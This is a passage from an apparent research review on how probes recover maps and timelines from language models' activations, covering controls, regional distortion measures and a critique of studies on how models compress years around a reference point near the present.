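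A globe probe like jacob_drori's also removes the break, as does using the sine and cosine of longitude as targets, since each has the same value at 180 degrees east as at 180 degrees west. *Tissot indicatrix for location encoders* (Cao and Mai, 2026) reports that SINR, a network that turns coordinates into vectors, takes this sine and cosine as inputs. One can also keep the flat map but cut it at 30 degrees west, in the Atlantic, where few people live. If the badly placed region moves when the cut moves, the coordinates caused the distortion.

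### Shared names and split names

If a list includes both London, England, and London, Ontario, and the researcher gives the model only the name "London", the model computes the same activation for each. The probe must then give both cities the same position. The squared error for the pair is smallest halfway between them, in the Atlantic at about 47 degrees north and 41 degrees west. The model may still represent both cities' locations accurately.

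*More than Correlation* adds the district to each name, as in "London, Ontario", to distinguish places that share a name, but this also tells the model part of the location. Gurnee and Tegmark, who counted 31 Washington Counties in the United States, removed duplicate city and county names from their US list unless one place had twice the population of the next largest. That makes it more likely, though not certain, that the model's activation is about the intended place.

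Barenholtz's results suggest how much it matters to identify which place a name refers to. He used Wikipedia2Vec, a set of static embeddings with separate vectors for words and for Wikipedia articles. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.61 for latitude and 0.66 for longitude, while using the vector of the correct article gave 0.79 for both. For year of death, the score rose from 0.65 to 0.80. Article vectors also contain information from links, so ambiguous names don't account for the whole gain. A simple check is to repeat the analysis using only names that appear once in a gazetteer (a directory of place names).

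Names that the tokenizer splits into several tokens cause a different problem, because the model has to combine the tokens. Before Llama-2-7B's first layer, averaging all the tokens in a name raises the R² for year of death from 0.31, with the last token alone, to 0.52. If the later layers combine tokens less well for rare names, the activations will contain little about location and the probe will predict places near the middle of the map. A region with many such names would look blurred or displaced because the model failed to recognise the names, even if it had no mistaken belief about where the places are. Comparing only names with the same number of tokens helps to separate these two kinds of error, as does taking the activation at a full stop after the name.

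### Skewed lists of places

The list of places affects the map because the probe minimizes the total error over that list. Regions with many entries have the most influence on the weights and shift the average position towards themselves. Gurnee and Tegmark's world list is uneven across continents. Among its places with a GloVe vector, Barenholtz counts 9,953 in the Americas, 9,614 in Europe, 7,104 in Asia, 3,526 in Oceania and 2,406 in Africa, although Africa has about 30 times as many people as Oceania.

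The many British railway stations could have a more specific effect. If most names that end in "station" are in Britain, a probe can learn to move any such name towards Britain, and would then place stations in India or Japan too far west. Gurnee and Tegmark were worried about unwanted correlations like this. They tested a related problem by fitting the probe without one type of place, such as natural features, and then scoring it on that type. With Llama-2-70B, this raised the average proximity error from 0.113 to 0.147, still far below the 0.5 of random guessing. The probe's weights mostly carry over between types of place, so quirks of one type can't explain most of the map, though those quirks could still explain an error of a few hundred kilometres.

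One can check for skew by refitting the probe with an equal number of places from each country, or with more weight on thinly covered countries, and scoring it on the same test places as before. Refitting it without the stations is another check. If a distortion changes when the list changes, it comes at least partly from the list. The list can distort the timeline in the same way. If it contained mostly ancient figures and had an average death year of 450 instead of 1450, a probe with the same R² would date someone who died in 450 correctly but place someone who died in 1950 at about 1628.

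### Control tasks

A control task is a deliberately meaningless task that shows how much a probe can achieve by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced the idea in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, for probes that predict which of 45 parts of speech, such as noun or verb, a word is. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained the probe to predict it. Because the labels were random, they expected a probe to learn them only by memorizing words. They defined *selectivity* as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

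On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5, so its slight advantage on the real task may come from memorization. The control also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes.

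For maps, the usual control shuffles the coordinates among the places. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* repeats this ten times and reports the share of the control error that the real probe removes:

$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{average error on the shuffled tasks}}$$

A plain shuffle of the locations is a weaker test here than it was for Hewitt and Liang. Their test set contained words that the probe had already seen, whereas most place names occur only once. Memorizing a false location for Paris doesn't help the probe predict the one assigned to Lyon. A probe trained on shuffled locations should therefore do no better on new names than guessing the average. If it does better, the split or the scoring is probably faulty.

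Controls are more useful when they keep part of the data's structure. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from successive positions in a model's written reasoning, where a probe might succeed just by recognising the position. It uses two controls. One gives every activation at a position the same random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 of the paper's main probes, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, did better on the real labels than on those shuffled within a position.

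Two controls test whether a probe's score depends on positions or only on countries. The first moves each country to a random point on the globe, so a probe can succeed only by identifying the country. If it scores almost as well on this scrambled world as on the real one, the arrangement of countries contributes little to its score. The second shuffles coordinates among towns in the same country. If the probe's score stays the same, it was not using information about where towns lie within their country.

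A probe's high score on random labels is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the probe produced the result by itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model instead of fitting separate weights to its activations. The probe scored 74.48 per cent on random parts of speech, less than 20 points below its score on the real ones. Interpreting that small gap as low selectivity contradicted the paper's other results, which suggested that the probe learned little by itself. *Probing via Prompting* attributes the contradiction to the assumption that random labels cannot be encoded in the model's representations.

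### Frequency, resampling and distances without a probe

A region can look distorted because the places listed for it are obscure. Researchers can check this by matching each place in the region with a place elsewhere that appears about as often in the training text, then comparing the errors. If the errors are then similar, frequency explains the distortion better than geography does.

Barenholtz used matching in a related test. He removed the directions associated with country names from GloVe vectors, then compared the effect with that of removing directions for random words of similar frequency. R² for latitude fell by 0.095 for country names and by 0.032 on average for the random words, so about a third of the drop was not specific to country names. For words about culture and language, R² fell by 0.019, against 0.020 for the matched random words, so that drop is not evidence that the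 probe relied on cultural vocabulary.

A distortion should also persist across different probes and samples. Ridge regression gives the same weights on the same data, so a new random seed matters only if it changes the split. Neural-network probes can also vary with their starting weights. Resampling should draw whole countries, because towns in one country tend to share errors. Barenholtz resampled this way when comparing Wikipedia2Vec's article vectors with Pythia-2.8B on 5,984 test places. The difference in R² was 0.00, but its 95 per cent interval ran from −0.09 to 0.05. Since the overall score is this uncertain even with so many places, a claim that one small country is displaced needs even more care.

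The last check uses no fitted probe. *More than Correlation* measured distances between the average activations of 100 countries and compared their order with the order of real distances. For GPT-Neo, Kendall's τ averaged 0.20 to 0.21 over the three measures of distance, so about 60 per cent of comparisons had the right order, against 50 per cent by chance. Shrinkage and the break in longitude cannot affect this result. But distances between activations also reflect language, wealth and other differences between countries, and here the activations were averaged over the whole prompt, including the words around the city's name, so weak agreement doesn't show that a map is absent. The method is more useful for confirming a particular distortion. Oceania is a good candidate, since Godey and colleagues found large errors there with a probe and Decoupes and colleagues found a distortion without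 one, though mostly in different models.

### A checklist

A researcher has good grounds for calling a distortion the model's own if it meets these conditions:

- It is larger than the distortion that appears when one shrinks the true map by the probe's measured slope.
- It stays in place with targets on a globe, or with the longitude cut in the Atlantic.
- It appears among names that refer to only one place and have the same number of tokens.
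- It remains when each country has equal weight and the comparison is with places of similar frequency.
- It disappears in the shuffled controls but recurs with other probes and when one resamples whole countries.
- Distances between activations show it too, or there is a specific reason why they would hide it.

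## Measuring which places and regions are misplaced

Once a distortion passes these checks, a researcher must still identify its form. Published work often does not distinguish between three patterns. A probe may place a whole country too far in one direction, scatter the country's towns widely around roughly the right spot, or put two neighbours too close together because they share a language or a history. Each pattern raises the average error, so telling them apart takes more than one measure.

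### Four measures

The simplest measure is the median error in kilometres for each country. A few gross mistakes, such as a town confused with a namesake overseas, barely affect the median, and it can reveal differences that don't show up in R². In Barenholtz's rerun, Wikipedia2Vec's article vectors and Pythia-2.8B had almost the same R² for coordinates, but the median error was 2,448 km for Wikipedia2Vec and 1,192 km for Pythia. The median error doesn't give a direction, though, and it can't distinguish a country that is shifted as a whole from one whose towns are scattered.

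To find the direction, one can subtract each place's true position from its predicted position, which gives an arrow $e_i$, and average the arrows over the country. This works best on a local map in kilometres, where a degree of longitude has its proper length. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert e_i\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar{e}\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert e_i-\bar{e}\rVert^2$$

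The first part comes from the average arrow $\bar{e}$, which is the movement of the country as a whole, and the second comes from differences between its towns. Before measuring either part, the researcher should shrink the true map by the probe's slope so that shrinkage doesn't count as movement.

A third measure concerns shape. One slides and rotates the recovered map of a region, without resizing it, until it fits the true map as closely as possible:

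$$\min_{R,\,t}\; \sum_i \lVert R\hat{y}_i + t - y_i\rVert^2$$

Here $R$ is a rotation and $t$ a shift. Any error left after this rigid alignment is a change in the region's shape. To see where the map is stretched or squeezed, one compares the distances between pairs of towns:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\lVert \hat{y}_i-\hat{y}_j\rVert}{\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert}$$

A ratio below 1 means the recovered map places the pair too close together, and a ratio above 1 means it places them too far apart. The ratio is only useful for towns that are far apart. If two villages are 5 km apart and each is misplaced by 500 km, the ratio is mostly noise.

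The fourth measure, which needs no probe, compares distances on Earth with distances between activations. The activation distance is usually the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If the two kinds of distance are closely correlated, nearby places have similar activations. This measure can show that the model places two regions too close together, but not where on the globe it places either of them.

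### A worked example

Imagine four towns at the corners of a rectangle that measures 800 km from west to east and 600 km from north to south. People in the two northern towns speak one language, and people in the two southern towns speak another. Three probes each misplace every town by exactly 250 km, in different ways:

- On the shifted map, all four towns move east.
- On the blurred map, the north-western town moves north, the north-eastern one south, the south-western one east and the south-eastern one west.
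- On the pulled map, towns that share a language move towards each other.

| Map | Median error | Average displacement | Typical error after alignment | Distance ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 250 km | 250 km east | 0 km | 1 for every pair |
| Blurred | 250 km | 0 km | 224 km | from 0.38 to 1.48 |
| Pulled | 250 km | 0 km | 250 km | 0.38 for the same language, 1 for north–south neighbours, 0.67 for diagonals |

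The median error is the same on all three maps. The average displacement identifies the shifted map, and the distance ratios identify the pulled map, where only pairs with a common language are so close together. But with four towns, chance can easily produce the same effect as a shared language, as it did for the southern pair on the blurred map, which also has a ratio of 0.38. A researcher therefore needs many pairs and should decide which to compare before looking at the map.

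### Distances between city vectors

Decoupes and colleagues made the most detailed regional comparison of distances. The 2025 version of their study, in the journal *Machine Learning*, covers ten models. Five of them, BERT, multilingual BERT, RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa and GeoLM, were trained to fill in masked words. The others are Llama 2, Llama 3, two versions of Mistral 7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Because GPT-3.5's vectors are not public, the study used vectors from OpenAI's ada-002 to measure distances instead.

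The first of the study's four indicators counts how many of the world's 4,916 cities with more than 100,000 people have their own entry in a model's vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary includes 60 per cent of Oceania's cities and 34 per cent of North America's, but about 5 per cent of those in Africa, Asia and South America. The indicator doesn't work for Llama and Mistral, because their vocabularies contain almost no cities, and the few exceptions, such as Bath, tend to be spelled like common words.

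The second indicator, which measures answers rather than activations, is the share of cities for which a model names the right country. For large cities, this share was lowest in Africa for only four of the nine models that gave usable answers, although Decoupes and colleagues describe Africa as the continent where models' knowledge is weakest. GPT-3.5 named the right country for 81 per cent of African cities and 71 per cent of European ones. Some errors in North America occurred because models tended to place American towns called Paris, Rome or Athens in Europe.

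The third indicator tests whether cosine distances match geographic distances among the 50 largest cities of each continent. The table shows the R² of a straight line fitted to these distances for five of the models.

| Continent | BERT | GeoLM | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | ada-002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| South America | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
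| Europe | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Africa | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Asia | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Oceania | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The match is weak everywhere, and usually weakest in Africa, South America and Oceania. GeoLM does relatively well in Europe and Asia, probably because its extra training used sentences generated from OpenStreetMap about neighbouring places. These scores can't be compared with a probe's R², because cosine distance reflects every difference between two cities, including size and fame, whereas a probe can pick out the directions that relate to location. This is how Llama-2-7B can score 0.88 with a probe when its best score here is 0.15.

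The fourth indicator, the geographical distortion index, is meant to find regions that are too close to the rest of the world or too far from it:

$$\text{GDI} = \frac{1+D_{\text{sem}}}{1+D_{\text{geo}}}$$

$D_{\text{sem}}$ is the cosine distance between two cities' vectors, and $D_{\text{geo}}$ is the cities' distance on Earth, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For each country, Decoupes and colleagues averaged over the distances from its three largest cities to the other cities in the comparison. An index below 1 should mean that the vectors are too close together, and an index above 1 that they are too far apart. Oceania had the lowest average in all eight models tested, with 0.88 for BERT, and Europe had the highest, with 1.11. Africa came second in every model. Within Europe, the eastern countries were abnormally far from other places.

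Oceania's remoteness alone could produce this agreement between models. Suppose a model's vectors contain no geographic information, and the cosine distance between any two cities is 0.2. A city with an average $D_{\text{geo}}$ of 0.3 would get an index of 0.92, and a remote city with 0.6 would get 0.75. Oceania would therefore look too close in any such model simply because it is remote. The published averages fit this explanation, since Oceania's is between 78 and 81 per cent of Europe's in all eight models, however much the models differ otherwise. The index shows that the vectors fail to reflect Oceania's remoteness, but it doesn't show a distortion specific to Oceania, so it gives only limited support to Godey and colleagues' finding of large probe errors there.

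The result for Africa has some support that doesn't depend on the index. On a map of BERT's cosine distances alone, Burkina Faso, Mauritania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo are among the countries farthest from the world's largest cities.

For each city, Decoupes and colleagues also found the five cities with the most similar vectors. For cities in China, western Europe and North America, these were often in the same country as the city itself. African cities had vectors closer to those of Western cities than to those of their own neighbours. But the list contains 582 African cities and 1,535 in Europe and North America, so cities picked at random would come from Europe and North America more than twice as often as from Africa. We can't tell how strong the effect is without comparing the result with random picks.

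### Model size and regional gaps

The models in that comparison differ in training text as well as size, so it can't isolate the effect of size. Godey and colleagues compared models of different sizes within each of several families, including GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Llama-2. They put each name from Gurnee and Tegmark's world list into the question "Where is X in the world?" and fitted a linear probe to the activations at the end of the name.

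R² rose steadily with model size in nearly every family. Larger models have longer activations, which give the probe more weights to adjust, so Godey and colleagues checked whether length alone could explain the gain. They doubled the length of each activation by joining it to a copy of itself, which added no information, and the scores fell slightly.

On their plotted maps, larger models seemed to be catching up in the Southern Hemisphere. The measurements did not bear this out. Among the Pythia models, the average squared error fell on every continent as size increased, but the gap between continents did not narrow significantly. They also computed the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

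$$G = \frac{\sum_{i,j}|x_i-x_j|}{2N\sum_i x_i}$$

Here $x_i$ is the average squared error in country $i$ and $N$ is the number of countries. (The paper prints the formula without the 2, which doesn't affect comparisons between models.) A coefficient of 0 means all countries have the same error. The coefficient rose with model size, both across countries and across continents, and Godey and colleagues concluded that larger models are more geographically biased.

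That conclusion holds for relative inequality. Suppose the squared error falls from 100 to 20 in one country and from 400 to 200 in another. The gap shrinks from 300 to 180, but the Gini coefficient rises from 0.30 to 0.41. Another of their results points the other way, since the tendency for southern places to have larger errors slowly weakens as models grow. The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that scale improves the map without making it equally accurate everywhere. In Llama-2 too, R² rose with model size, while Gurnee and Tegmark's proximity error, averaged over countries, barely changed.

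Godey and colleagues measured regional errors in degrees on a flat map, so the jump in longitude from 180° to −180° probably inflates their figure for Oceania. South Asia and South America are far from that jump, so their large errors are more likely to be real.

Later studies also find that larger models do not always know geography better, though they mostly test models' answers rather than their internal representations. BERT, with 110 million parameters, named the country of a capital correctly 58 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent for the first version of Mistral 7B. Decoupes and colleagues attribute this result to training text. Regional gaps persist in newer models. In *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025), GPT-4.1 scored 33.1 per cent in Africa and 65.2 per cent in Europe at reconstructing routes. Neither study repeats the regional probe on a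 newer model, so the claim about scale still depends on models released by 2023.

### Whole regions shifted

There is little evidence that ordinary probes shift whole countries far. Barenholtz replaced each prediction from Llama-2-7B with the average prediction for the place's country, which raised R² for latitude from 0.88 to 0.93. Using each country's true average latitude would have given 0.96. Misplaced countries therefore account for about 0.03 of the 0.12 of variance that the original predictions left unexplained, and errors that differ between towns in the same country account for the other 0.09. The split is similar for longitude.

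Shrinkage accounts for part of that 0.03. A slope of 0.88 would by itself contribute about 0.014, which is (1 − 0.88)². But these figures are averages over all the places on the list, so a country with only a few entries could still be far from its true position.

Large shifts appear when the probe's training set leaves out a whole continent. Barenholtz's probe on Llama-2-7B, when trained without European places, missed their latitude by a median of 34 degrees, or about 3,800 km. With a random split of all the places, the median error was 3 degrees. Gurnee and Tegmark reported that when they left out one country at a time, the probe put its places in the right direction relative to other places but in the wrong absolute position. These errors may come from the probe, which had no examples from the omitted region for learning to convert activations into degrees.

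For ordinary splits, any shift of a particular country can be seen only in the published figures. Gurnee and Tegmark, Godey and colleagues, and Barenholtz all plot predicted locations on a world map, but none reports an average displacement for each country. Such maps are easy to misread, as the apparent improvement in the Southern Hemisphere showed.

### Regions blurred

Blurring is the best documented of the three patterns. The 0.09 that comes from differences between towns is evidence of it. If the probe had put every town at its country's centre, only 0.04 of the variance would have remained as error, so it must scatter towns widely as well as failing to separate them properly. How this scatter varies by region is unknown. Godey and colleagues found larger squared errors in South Asia and South America, but these errors don't distinguish scatter from a shift.

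Comparing representations of country names directly, without a probe, shows a related effect. *Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) averaged BERT's last four layers to represent 134 countries whose names are each a single entry in its vocabulary. France's representation had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of 21 other countries, and Haiti's with those of 59. Countries mentioned rarely in BERT's training text tend to be poorer, and their representations were generally less distinct. The earlier *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* also found that the names of European and North American countries were more distinct from one another than those of African and South American countries.

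The difference between rare and frequent country names is usually smaller than the one between Haiti and France. The average similarity was 0.610 among the least frequent tenth of names and 0.582 among the most frequent tenth. Frequency explained only 8 per cent of the variation in how distinct a country was, and 9 per cent when every name appeared in identical sentences. A probe may also find a small difference in location between two very similar vectors, so similar vectors do not necessarily make the map less precise.

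Models blur locations within a city more severely. Chu and colleagues grouped activations from recent models by similarity and plotted the groups on a map of Los Angeles. Before the models received extra geographic training, each group was spread almost at random across the city.

### Neighbours pulled together

Cities in the same country have more similar vectors than cities in different countries, according to *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*. The average cosine similarity was 0.51 within countries and 0.24 between countries for Word2Vec, 0.77 and 0.65 for the large version of BERT, and 0.90 and 0.89 for GPT-2. A shared language or history could produce this difference by drawing places together, but an accurate map would also show it, because cities in the same country are physically closer.

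A researcher would have to compare pairs of places at similar distances to separate these explanations. Geneva, for example, is about 110 km from Lyon and 130 km from Bern. It shares a language with Lyon, which is in France, and a country with Bern, where people mainly speak German. If a shared language makes the model place cities too close together, Geneva should be too close to Lyon. If a shared country does, Geneva should be too close to Bern. The researcher would need many such pairs, because fame and size also affect similarity.

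Neither *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* nor Decoupes and colleagues make this comparison. The similarity between African and Western cities could reflect colonial languages and history, but Decoupes and colleagues suspect it reflects which cities appear together in print.

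## Measuring how periods of history are compressed

A map is compressed where a probe or a model puts two places too close together. For historical time, compression can mean two things, which need to be measured separately. A model may give people and events dates that are too close together, or it may treat two years from the distant past, such as 1615 and 1625, as more alike than 2005 and 2015. Either can occur without the other. For example, a model that knows the *Mayflower* sailed in 1620 can still rate 1615 and 1625 as almost the same.

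### Errors in dates

A probe for historical figures can have a large typical error without compressing the timeline, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out and leave the average distance between centuries unchanged. To measure compression, a researcher can average the predicted dates for everyone who died in each century, then divide the gap between neighbouring averages by the true gap. If the timeline shrinks uniformly with a slope of 0.785, this ratio is about 0.79 everywhere. If the ratio were 0.79 between the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries but 0.40 between the eighth and ninth, the recovered timeline would be more compressed in the early Middle Ages.

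The probe can also hide compression. Its weights are fitted to predict the calendar year, which pushes its output toward even spacing even if the activations are spaced unevenly. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found a similar effect with plain numbers. Principal components, computed without using the numbers' values, showed gaps between consecutive numbers narrowing as the numbers grew. A method fitted to the values also recovered the numbers but did not show the narrowing. An evenly spaced timeline from a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model itself spaces time evenly.

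Researchers can also test models without a probe by asking them for dates. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025) collected major events from 1750 to 2023 from Wikipedia, removed those whose descriptions mentioned a year, and asked six models to date the rest. The models dated many events to the right year. When they had to give the exact day, accuracy fell by 27 per cent for GPT-4 and by 75 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, with the other four in between. Although the models dated events reasonably well, they had trouble saying which of two events came first. Dating events and ordering them are evidently separate abilities, so they need to be tested separately.

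### A million pairs of years

Li and colleagues made the most detailed study of how models compare year numbers, released in July 2025 and published in the proceedings of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in March 2026. They tested twelve models, which were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, six sizes of Qwen2.5 from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion. Each model rated the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1, for a million ratings per model. Subtracting a rating from 1 gives a distance. A control experiment replaced "year" with "number" in the prompt, so that the models compared values such as 1874 as plain numbers.

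Li and colleagues then tested how well three formulas predicted these distances. The *log-linear distance* depends on the ratio of the two numbers:

$$d_{\log}(i,j) = |\log i - \log j|$$

The compression follows the Weber–Fechner law from the psychology of perception, which holds that people notice relative rather than absolute differences. For example, people can easily feel ten extra grams in a letter but not in a suitcase.

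The *Levenshtein distance*, or edit distance, treats years as strings of digits and counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. By this measure, 1525 and 1925 are 1 apart, while 1999 and 2000 are 4 apart.

The *reference-log-linear distance* measures time from a reference year $R$, the year around which a model appears to judge differences between dates most finely:

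$$d_{\text{ref}}(i,j) = \begin{cases} \big|\log|R-i| - \log|R-j|\big| & \text{if both years are on the same side of } R \\[4pt] \big|\log|R-i| + \log|R-j|\big| & \text{if they are on opposite sides} \end{cases}$$

Li and colleagues set the reference year $R$ to 2025. The years 1525 and 1535 are then 500 and 490 years from the reference year, so they are log(500/490) = 0.02 apart. The years 2010 and 2020 are 15 and 5 years from it, so they are log(15/5) = 1.10 apart, about 54 times as far. Under the log-linear distance, the sixteenth-century pair is farther apart than the recent pair, but only by a factor of about 1.3 (0.0065 compared with 0.0050).

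The table gives each formula's R² for ten of the twelve models. It leaves out Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B because none of the formulas predicted their year ratings at all.

| Model | Years: log-linear | Years: edit | Years: reference | Numbers: log-linear | Numbers: edit | Numbers: reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.551 | 0.424 | 0.580 | 0.761 | 0.403 | 0.590 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.490 | 0.439 | 0.582 | 0.708 | 0.359 | 0.492 |
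| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.231 | 0.160 | 0.221 | 0.499 | 0.331 | 0.476 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.008 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 0.541 | 0.213 | 0.371 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.367 | 0.437 | 0.418 | 0.791 | 0.458 | 0.576 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.541 | 0.468 | 0.626 | 0.792 | 0.362 | 0.549 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.401 | 0.431 | 0.429 | 0.621 | 0.515 | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.278 | 0.301 | 0.315 | 0.537 | 0.276 | 0.329 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.481 | 0.372 | 0.453 | 0.713 | 0.239 | 0.414 |
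| GPT-4o | 0.449 | 0.401 | 0.535 | 0.632 | 0.527 | 0.647 |

The reference distance predicted the year ratings best for six of the ten models in the table, though its lead was small in several cases. Six is half of all twelve models, not "most" as Li and colleagues report. They conclude that larger models spontaneously adopt a reference point near the present and compress time on either side of it.

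In the control experiment, the word "year" often changed which formula best predicted a model's ratings. Log-linear distance was the best predictor for nine of the twelve models when they rated numbers, but for only two when they rated years. The reference distance, however, fitted the ratings of plain numbers better than those of years for eight of the twelve models, and it was the best of the three formulas for GPT-4o's numbers as well as its years. A plain number has no present to refer to, so the reference distance must reflect something other than time in these ratings.

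### Problems with the reference distance

The formula has no value for 2025, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. This affects only 1,999 of the million pairs and is easy to fix, for example by adding a small constant before taking the logarithm.

The distance between years on opposite sides of 2025 also depends on the unit of time. The years 2015 and 2035 are each 10 years from the reference year, so the distance between them is log 10 + log 10 = 4.6 when measured in years. In months it is log 120 + log 120 = 9.6, and in decades it is log 1 + log 1 = 0. For years on the same side, the unit cancels because the difference between two logarithms depends only on a ratio. Even in years, the formula puts 2024 and 2026 at a distance of 0, and it puts 2015 closer to 1525 (3.9) than to 2035 (4.6).

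Adding the logarithms also makes the distance between two years on opposite sides of 2025 almost always much larger than the distance between two years on the same side. Over the thousand years tested, the average distance is about 10.4 for pairs on opposite sides and about 1 for pairs on the same side. Whether a pair straddles 2025 explains about 94 per cent of the variance in the reference distance, so the compression of the distant past, which the formula was meant to capture, falls within the remaining 6 per cent.

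Digits offer another explanation for a good fit. Years up to 1999 begin with 1 and later ones with 2, so for 95 per cent of pairs, having different first digits is the same as lying on opposite sides of 2025. One can work out what R² the formulas would give for two very simple raters:

| Imaginary rater | Log-linear | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings depend only on whether the first digits match | 0.50 | 0.86 |
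| Ratings fall by the same amount for every year of separation | 0.99 | 0.69 |

A rater that looks only at the first digit of each year has no sense of time, yet the reference distance predicts its ratings far better than the log-linear distance does. The higher R² for the reference distance in six models could therefore reflect either compression around the present or a division between years that begin with 1 and years that begin with 2. The edit distance doesn't control for this, since it gives a change in the first digit no more weight than a change in the last.

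A rater with an even sense of time would get an R² of 0.99 on the log-linear distance, because the logarithm is nearly linear between 1525 and 2524. One year at the start of that range counts only 1.7 times as much as one at the end. A high R² for the log-linear distance is therefore weak evidence of compression. The plain number of years between two dates would have been a useful fourth formula for comparison.

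A better-behaved distance places every year on a single scale and then subtracts:

$$f(y) = \operatorname{sign}(y-R)\,\log\!\left(1 + \frac{|y-R|}{c}\right), \qquad d(i,j) = |f(i) - f(j)|$$

The sign is −1 for years before $R$ and +1 for years after it, and $f(R)$ is 0. The constant $c$ is a length of time, so the unit cancels. With $R$ = 2025 and $c$ = 10 years, 1525 and 1535 are still 0.02 apart, 2010 and 2020 are 0.51 apart, and 2015 is closer to 2035 (1.4) than to 1525 (3.2). This version requires choosing a second constant. A simpler check is to repeat the original regression using only pairs of years between 1525 and 1999. All of these years begin with 1 and lie before 2025, so any remaining advantage for the reference distance would have to come from how it spaces the past.

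### Estimating the reference year

Li and colleagues fixed the reference year, $R$, at 2025 instead of fitting it to the data. A year has numerical, temporal and other meanings that jointly affect the ratings, and they explain in the published version that fitting $R$ freely "generally leads to uninterpretable results". A common value also makes the models easier to compare. But if the best-fitting year is often implausible, that is evidence against the formula and should be reported. Plotting R² for every candidate year would show whether it peaks near the present or at 2000, where the first digit changes. Most of the models also came out in 2024, so their training text ends before 2025.

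Li and colleagues also estimated the models' reference years without the formula. They slid a five-year window along the timeline and looked for where a model rated neighbouring years as least alike. They found a relatively clear reference year for five models: 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 for Qwen2.5-14B, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2024 for GPT-4o.

These estimates are better evidence for a reference year than the regressions are. All five lie within 15 years of 2025, in a range of a thousand years, and neither log-linear compression nor an even sense of time would produce a point of greatest sensitivity there. Changes in digits may have shifted the exact years, because a five-year window centred on 2010, 2011 or 2020 includes the start of a decade, where two digits change at once. But this happens in every decade, so it can't explain why the windows with the lowest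 similarity are in the twenty-first century. Running the window over the ratings of plain numbers would show whether the word "year" is necessary for the effect. The estimates also differ between models, and if Llama-3.1-70B's reference year is 2010, the formula with $R$ = 2025 puts the most detail in the wrong place for that model.

The models also rated pairs of future years as more alike than pairs of past years. The reference distance is symmetrical around 2025, so it doesn't predict this difference. Li and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because future years have fewer documented events to distinguish them. Compression of plain numbers would also have this effect, because the ratio of 2434 to 2424 is smaller than the ratio of 1625 to 1615.

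### Neurons that respond to years

Li and colleagues also looked for signs of a reference year inside the ten open models. They gave each model every value from 1525 to 2524 twice, once after the word "Year" and once after "Number", and recorded the individual neurons in the small network within each layer. To count as "temporal-preferential", a neuron had to meet three conditions:

- Its average activation after "Year" exceeded that after "Number" by more than two standard deviations.
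- The difference was statistically significant (p below 0.0001) after a correction for the number of neurons tested.
- The activation was higher after "Year" for more than 95 per cent of the values.

Typically between 0.67 and 1.71 per cent of a model's neurons passed, mostly in the middle and late layers. Li and colleagues averaged the 1,000 neurons with the largest differences. In several models the average was lowest at a particular year and rose on both sides of it, most clearly in Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

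They then fitted the activations of these neurons in each layer to the logarithm of the time from 2025, treating past and future separately:

$$\text{activation} = \alpha \log|2025 - y| + \beta$$

For past years, the logarithmic fit at layer 71 of Qwen2.5-72B had an R² of 0.756, which Li and colleagues describe as strong. But an activation that changed by the same amount every year would reach about 0.77 in the same regression, because elapsed time and its logarithm are closely correlated over the 500 years before 2025. The R² of 0.756 therefore doesn't show that the response is logarithmic rather than linear. It is also the highest of many layers' scores, and choosing the layer this way biases the result upward. To test for compression, a researcher would have to compare the logarithmic fit with a straight line and choose the layer on one set of years before scoring it on another.

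The low point near the present is harder to dismiss, since a straight line through the whole range would not have one. The selection procedure chose neurons that respond more to the word "Year" than to "Number" at nearly every value, with no condition on how they respond to different years, so it didn't create the low point either.

### Distances decoded from layers

Li and colleagues also recorded each model's activation at the last token of the prompt while the model compared two years. They fitted linear probes to predict each of the three distances from these activations, using about 500,000 pairs of years. The probes covered every layer of the smaller models and about 25 layers of the three largest.

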